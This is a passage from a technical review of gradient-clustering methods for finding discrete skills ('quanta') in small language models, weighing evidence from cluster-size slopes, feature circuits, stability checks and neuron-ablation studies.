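Here $u_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $r$ lists how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong tokens, as shares that add up to 1. For two examples with the same correct token, the cosine between the error vectors is

$$\cos(e,e') = \frac{1 + r\cdot r'}{\sqrt{(1+\lVert r\rVert^2)(1+\lVert r'\rVert^2)}} \;\ge\; \frac12 ,$$

because $r\cdot r'$ can't be negative and neither length can exceed 1. With different correct tokens, the cosine is usually close to 0, as we saw earlier for large vocabularies.

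Every other layer's gradient is computed from this error vector, so leaving out the output layer's gradients doesn't remove the similarity, although that layer blends related tokens and so changes the exact values. The gradients also depend on the model's activations, which can make them very different for two predictions of the same token. But sharing a token still gives the two gradients some similarity unrelated to skill. This may be why the predictions in so many clusters share one output token, and perhaps also why copying was hard to cluster, since a copied token can be any token.

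To separate token from skill, one would compare examples that have the same correct token for different reasons. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks at such cases with a related method. It describes each example by one number per attention head (a part of the model that moves information between positions in the text). The number measures how the loss on the example moves together with the overall loss when the head's parameters are randomly perturbed near their trained values. The paper notes that clustering these numbers would be formally related to QDG if the loss had no flat directions around the trained parameters.

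They applied this to 780,000 tokens and Pythia-14M, an even smaller model, and connected each example only to its 45 nearest neighbours. Their algorithm doesn't need a cluster count. It grows a group around a random starting example and keeps the group if little of its edge weight leads outside. It returned 510 clusters, and some of them split a single token by its use:

| Token | Use in one cluster | Use in another cluster |
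| --- | --- | --- |
| Asterisk | Multiplication in algebra | Emphasis in formatted text |
| Opening parenthesis | Before a function's argument | Before a multiple-choice option |
| Dollar sign | Start of a formula | End of a formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time of day | Part of a hexadecimal number |

Another cluster grouped "will", "must", "should" and "would" when they followed a subject. These examples show that clusters can match a word's function more closely than token identity does. However, Gordon and colleagues picked the examples by hand and don't report how often the method separates different uses of the same token.

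They also repeated the analysis with equally strong noise in all directions, instead of noise that avoids steep increases in loss. This produced only 288 clusters, each with a less varied mix of tokens, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. With equal noise, covariances between losses reduce to dot products of gradients, so this result is a reason to suspect that QDG follows tokens more closely than their method does. The evidence is indirect because they never clustered the gradients themselves.

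### A slope of −1.24

Pythia's loss fell with parameter count at an exponent of 0.083, so the theory also predicts that cluster sizes should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 on the envelope between ranks 100 and 1,000. Over that range, the sizes fell by a factor of about 17, compared with the predicted 12. They estimated from their simulation that the uncertainty was at least 0.2, and considered the two slopes consistent.

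The expected slope is not exact either. The exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit to the first six Pythia models, leaving out the seventh, which broke the trend. The loss also fell with training steps, at exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. The theory's formula for training steps converts those exponents to slopes of −1.04 to −1.06, which puts the measured value at the edge of the stated uncertainty.

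In the parity test, the error went the other way: the measured slope was −1.1, too flat by 0.3. If the same bias applied to language, the true slope would be about −1.54 and $\alpha$ would be 0.54, more than six times the value from the loss curve. We shouldn't take that correction literally, because the networks, the data and probably the noise all differ, but assuming that QDG has no bias on text would be just as arbitrary. If the language model had produced the parity test's slope of −1.1, the result would have seemed to confirm the theory almost perfectly.

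Even without bias, an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes the parity task's 0.4.

The ranks used for the fit are another problem. If 1,000 quanta shared the 10,000 tokens as the theory predicts, the quantum at rank 100 would have about 12 examples and the one at rank 1,000 would have one. In the simulation that looked most like the language results, a group needed roughly 13 examples among 10,000 to stand out from the noise. If real gradients are that noisy, Michaud and colleagues fitted the slope almost entirely to groups too small to show up in the leading eigenvectors. The cluster sizes could still be roughly right, since the simulated envelopes followed the planted slopes to within about 0.2, but the assignment of examples to those clusters would be unreliable.

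The filters probably affect the slope too. Removing the most common skills, such as copying, flattens the curve a little. Without the top ten, a slope of −1.083 becomes −1.04 over the same ranks. The loss cutoff should steepen the curve, because a small model is less likely to have learned a rare skill well enough to pass it. That could explain some of the extra steepness.

Word frequencies could also explain a slope in this region more simply. In ordinary text, they follow Zipf's law, with a slope of about −1. If most clusters each contain predictions of a single token, their sizes may mainly reflect how often each predictable token occurs. One could check this by grouping the same 10,000 examples by correct token, without gradients, and plotting the group sizes. If that curve also had a slope near −1.24, the cluster sizes would not be evidence for quanta.

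I therefore consider the slope weak support for the theory. The theory would have failed this test if the slope had been −2, for instance, but explanations without quanta could also pass it. Later work has mostly assumed the power law. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that skill frequencies have a Zipf tail and derives from this a joint law for model size and unique data.

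### Two mechanisms in one cluster

Marks and colleagues took the clusters further in 2024, in a paper they revised in 2025. They used the same Pythia model and asked which internal parts produce the predictions in each cluster. They also tried other ways of describing an example:

- the model's activations, meaning the numbers that pass through it as it processes the text
- the activations of sparse autoencoder features
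- the indirect effect of each activation or feature, which is the estimated change in the prediction if one set it to zero
- the gradient with respect to the parameters, as in QDG

Activations describe everything the model represents at that point, including things it doesn't use to predict the next token. Indirect effects give more weight to what matters for the prediction, which is closer to the aim of QDG. Marks and colleagues ran spectral clustering on 8,192 examples for every variant except parameter gradients. They don't report a score that ranks the variants.

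They chose $k$ to maximise the number of clusters with more than one example. This avoids a result full of isolated points, but it doesn't measure whether the members of a cluster belong together. A perfect clustering of the parity sample would have about 265 such clusters, but dividing all 10,000 examples into pairs would give 5,000 and so score higher. In practice, spectral clustering starts to produce single-example clusters well before $k$ reaches 5,000, which limits the problem, but the rule still favours splitting common skills across several clusters.

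To study a cluster, Marks and colleagues estimated the indirect effect of every sparse autoencoder feature on the correct token's probability, averaged these effects over the cluster's examples, and kept the strongest features and the connections between them. They call the result a feature circuit. The best evidence for this technique comes from grammar tests they designed by hand, in which circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance.

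Two of the clusters looked like single skills until their circuits were examined. In one of them, cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before an infinitive. Its circuit has two largely separate paths. One responds to words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object between the verb and the infinitive, as in "They asked us to".

In cluster 382, the model continues a sequence of numbers or letters. Some features in the circuit increment many different numbers, while others are narrow induction features, each tied to one item. For example, one induction feature detects a new "A" after an earlier "A3" and retrieves the 3, which an incrementing feature then turns into a 4.

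Neither cluster corresponds to a single skill, but apparently for different reasons. "They were excited to" and "They asked us to" seem to need different mechanisms, so cluster 475 probably merges two skills that a finer clustering might separate. In cluster 382, copying and incrementing seem to work together on the same prediction. That would make those examples polygenic, and no choice of $k$ would give them a correct single label. A circuit averages effects over the whole cluster, so it can't show whether two mechanisms occur together in the same example. Testing that would require computing the effects for each example separately.

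Cluster 382 also shows that the filter for copying misses some tokens that the model predicts with its copying mechanism. Marks and colleagues removed a token if it had followed the same token earlier in the text. The 4 after "A" passes the filter because "A4" has not appeared yet, even though the model uses its copying mechanism to predict the 4.

Marks and colleagues produced thousands of clusters and circuits and described their evaluation as "an important open problem".

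### Larger models

QDG has been used only on small models because its gradients take up too much storage on larger ones. The gradients of 10,000 examples in a model with seven billion parameters would fill about 280 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Random projection reduces their size, as does computing them for only a small set of trainable parameters. Researchers have since used these methods to cluster gradients from larger models, but into far fewer groups.

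The largest of these models is CodeLlama-7B, which *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* used for the 82% hand check described earlier. The four clusters correspond to algorithms, database and web code, mathematical reasoning, and basic programming grammar. Each of these subject areas would contain many quanta. After recovering the two known teachers, *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* applied gradient clustering to NuminaMath, a mixed collection of mathematics problems whose groups are unknown. It judged the clusters by whether they improved training.

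No 2026 study appears to have looked for hundreds of skills in a large model by clustering per-sample gradients. Gordon and colleagues applied a related method to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using up to 40 GPUs and up to five days per model. They found fewer clusters in the larger models, with 510 in the smallest and 249 in the largest. A larger model should have learned more skills, so the method must be missing more of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that distances are noisier and that larger models respond to more patterns at once. They think a sparse decomposition may work better than clustering at that size.

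Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, analysed activations instead of gradients in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They averaged each model's activations over each solution to a mathematics problem, then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these averages varied most. In both models, the first direction had symbolic calculus at one end. At the other end, Llama had conceptual reasoning about discrete structures and Qwen had strategy arguments from combinatorics. The models may organise the same material differently, or the difference may be an effect of the method, which forces all directions to be perpendicular whether or not skills are.

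### Reading and stability

Without labels, researchers usually check clusters by reading them. Gordon and colleagues did this more systematically than Michaud and colleagues had. They drew 30 of their 510 clusters at random, so that they weren't showing only the best ones, and found that in most of the 30, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

Reading a cluster's examples still can't show how the model predicts them. Cluster 475 would pass any test based on reading, since "predicts *to* before an infinitive" describes every example in it. People also notice some patterns more easily than others. When Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe sparse autoencoder features, the raters often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A useful control would be to mix in fake clusters, each made of random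 examples with the same correct token, and check whether readers find a theme in those too.

Clusters could also be checked for stability. A cluster that reflects a real skill should reappear with different random starts, slightly different values of $k$, a new sample of text, or a second model trained from another seed. Michaud and colleagues compared curves for many values of $k$ but did not report whether the same examples stayed clustered together.

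Gordon and colleagues tested whether the examples in each of their Pythia-14M clusters also cluster together in five larger Pythia models. They measured the share of each cluster's edge weight that leads outside it, which is about 1 for a random set of examples. For their clusters, it was well below 1 in every model. They also looked for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M that were unusually active on at least 80% of a cluster's examples, and found one for 259 of the 510 clusters. Almost all of these features were active on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters.

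Both results show that the clusters aren't accidents of one small model. They are weaker evidence that the clusters are skills, because grouping samples by output token would probably pass both tests. That grouping is the same for every seed and model, and autoencoders learn many features that respond to particular tokens. A stability score should therefore be compared with the score for that grouping.

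### Predicting something new

A stricter test is whether the clusters predict something that wasn't used to make them, and several teams have tested whether they improve training. The two gradient studies got better results by training on clusters. Kang and colleagues selected training examples along their recovered directions and raised accuracy by up to 20% on one set of mathematics problems and 41% on a harder one. This worked better than selecting examples by human-defined skills, so the directions are useful, but it doesn't show that they are separate skills, since a mixture of several skills could be just as good a basis for choosing data. Kang and colleagues also used short trial runs to pick the best direction for each model, so the gains don't apply to a typical direction.

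The quantization hypothesis suggests a more specific prediction, that if all examples in a cluster depend on one quantum, the model should learn to predict them at about the same time. Michaud and colleagues had most of what they needed to test this, because they evaluated the four smallest Pythia models at 143 points during training for another experiment. One could take each cluster from the finished model, find when the loss on each example dropped, and compare the spread of those times with the spread for random examples that have the same correct token. A narrower spread within clusters would support treating them as quanta, though a model can also learn two skills at the same time by coincidence. If the spread were no narrower, that interpretation would be hard to defend.

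Like every other check in this section, this test also works on parity, where the planted skills are known. An experimenter could therefore measure how well it distinguishes good clusters from bad ones before using it on language models.

### Switching off the mechanism

Similar gradients are only indirect evidence that a cluster of examples shares a mechanism, and they don't identify the mechanism. The direct test is to find the parts of the network that the cluster supposedly depends on and switch them off. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, though they grouped neurons instead of examples.

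For each of about ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues scored every neuron by its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log probability with respect to that activation. This score estimates how much the neuron contributes to the prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and connected neurons that appeared together on more prompts than their individual frequencies would explain. They then used an algorithm to divide this graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected neurons. The user doesn't have to specify the number of communities, but does have to set a resolution that controls how fine they are. They ran the algorithm at six resolutions and pooled the results.

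They tested each community on new prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. A community explains a prompt within a set of layers if it passes three tests:

1. Removing the community changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Removing all the other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are active on many prompts, changes it little (at most 0.2).
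3. Removing the community and the other neurons together changes it substantially.

The third test checks that the model needs the layer as a whole, because any group of neurons would seem sufficient in a layer the model could do without.

One community has six neurons, in six different layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping them and removing nearly all of the other 86,000 neurons in those layers gave 0.053. Of the roughly 20,000 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". Most behaviors don't have clear boundaries, but the text shows where this one applies, so they could measure both how much of the behavior the community covers and how specific the community is to it.

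Across all communities of at most 128 neurons, 10.3% of the new prompts had an explanation in at least one layer. This is a partial explanation, because the rest of the model continues to work normally:

| Layers that one community must explain | Share of new prompts |
| --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

With thousands of communities and many combinations of layers, some would pass by luck. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons among communities within each layer, which preserves the communities' sizes and layers. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.9%. This kind of shuffle can't be used to check QDG's slope, because it would not change the slope.

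The other 90% of prompts may depend on mechanisms that involve many neurons, or the method may have missed the right groups. It considers only the last position in the prompt and ignores attention heads. Its results also depend on the resolution, much as QDG's depend on $k$. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts, a little over half of what all six explained together. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one community, just as an example in QDG can have only one label, but a prompt can involve several communities.

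A language model sorted the communities found at one resolution by function. It labeled 42% as completing common phrases, 20% as suppressing a particular word, and less than 4% as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying from context. Shilov and colleagues caution that these labels may be inaccurate. Still, a different method applied to a much larger model also found mostly small, token-level behaviors, even without QDG's loss cutoff.

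One could test QDG's clusters in the same way. For each cluster, one would use half of the examples to find the neurons with the largest average effect on the correct token. Removing those neurons should spoil the predictions on the other half and leave those on other clusters mostly intact, including clusters with the same correct token. Applying the test to cluster 475 should show whether one set of neurons supports both kinds of "to" or each kind needs its own.

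The experimenter would have to remove neurons in groups, because testing them one at a time can make each seem unimportant. In the community for "an", removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, but removing all six raised the average divergence from 0.06 to 4.56.
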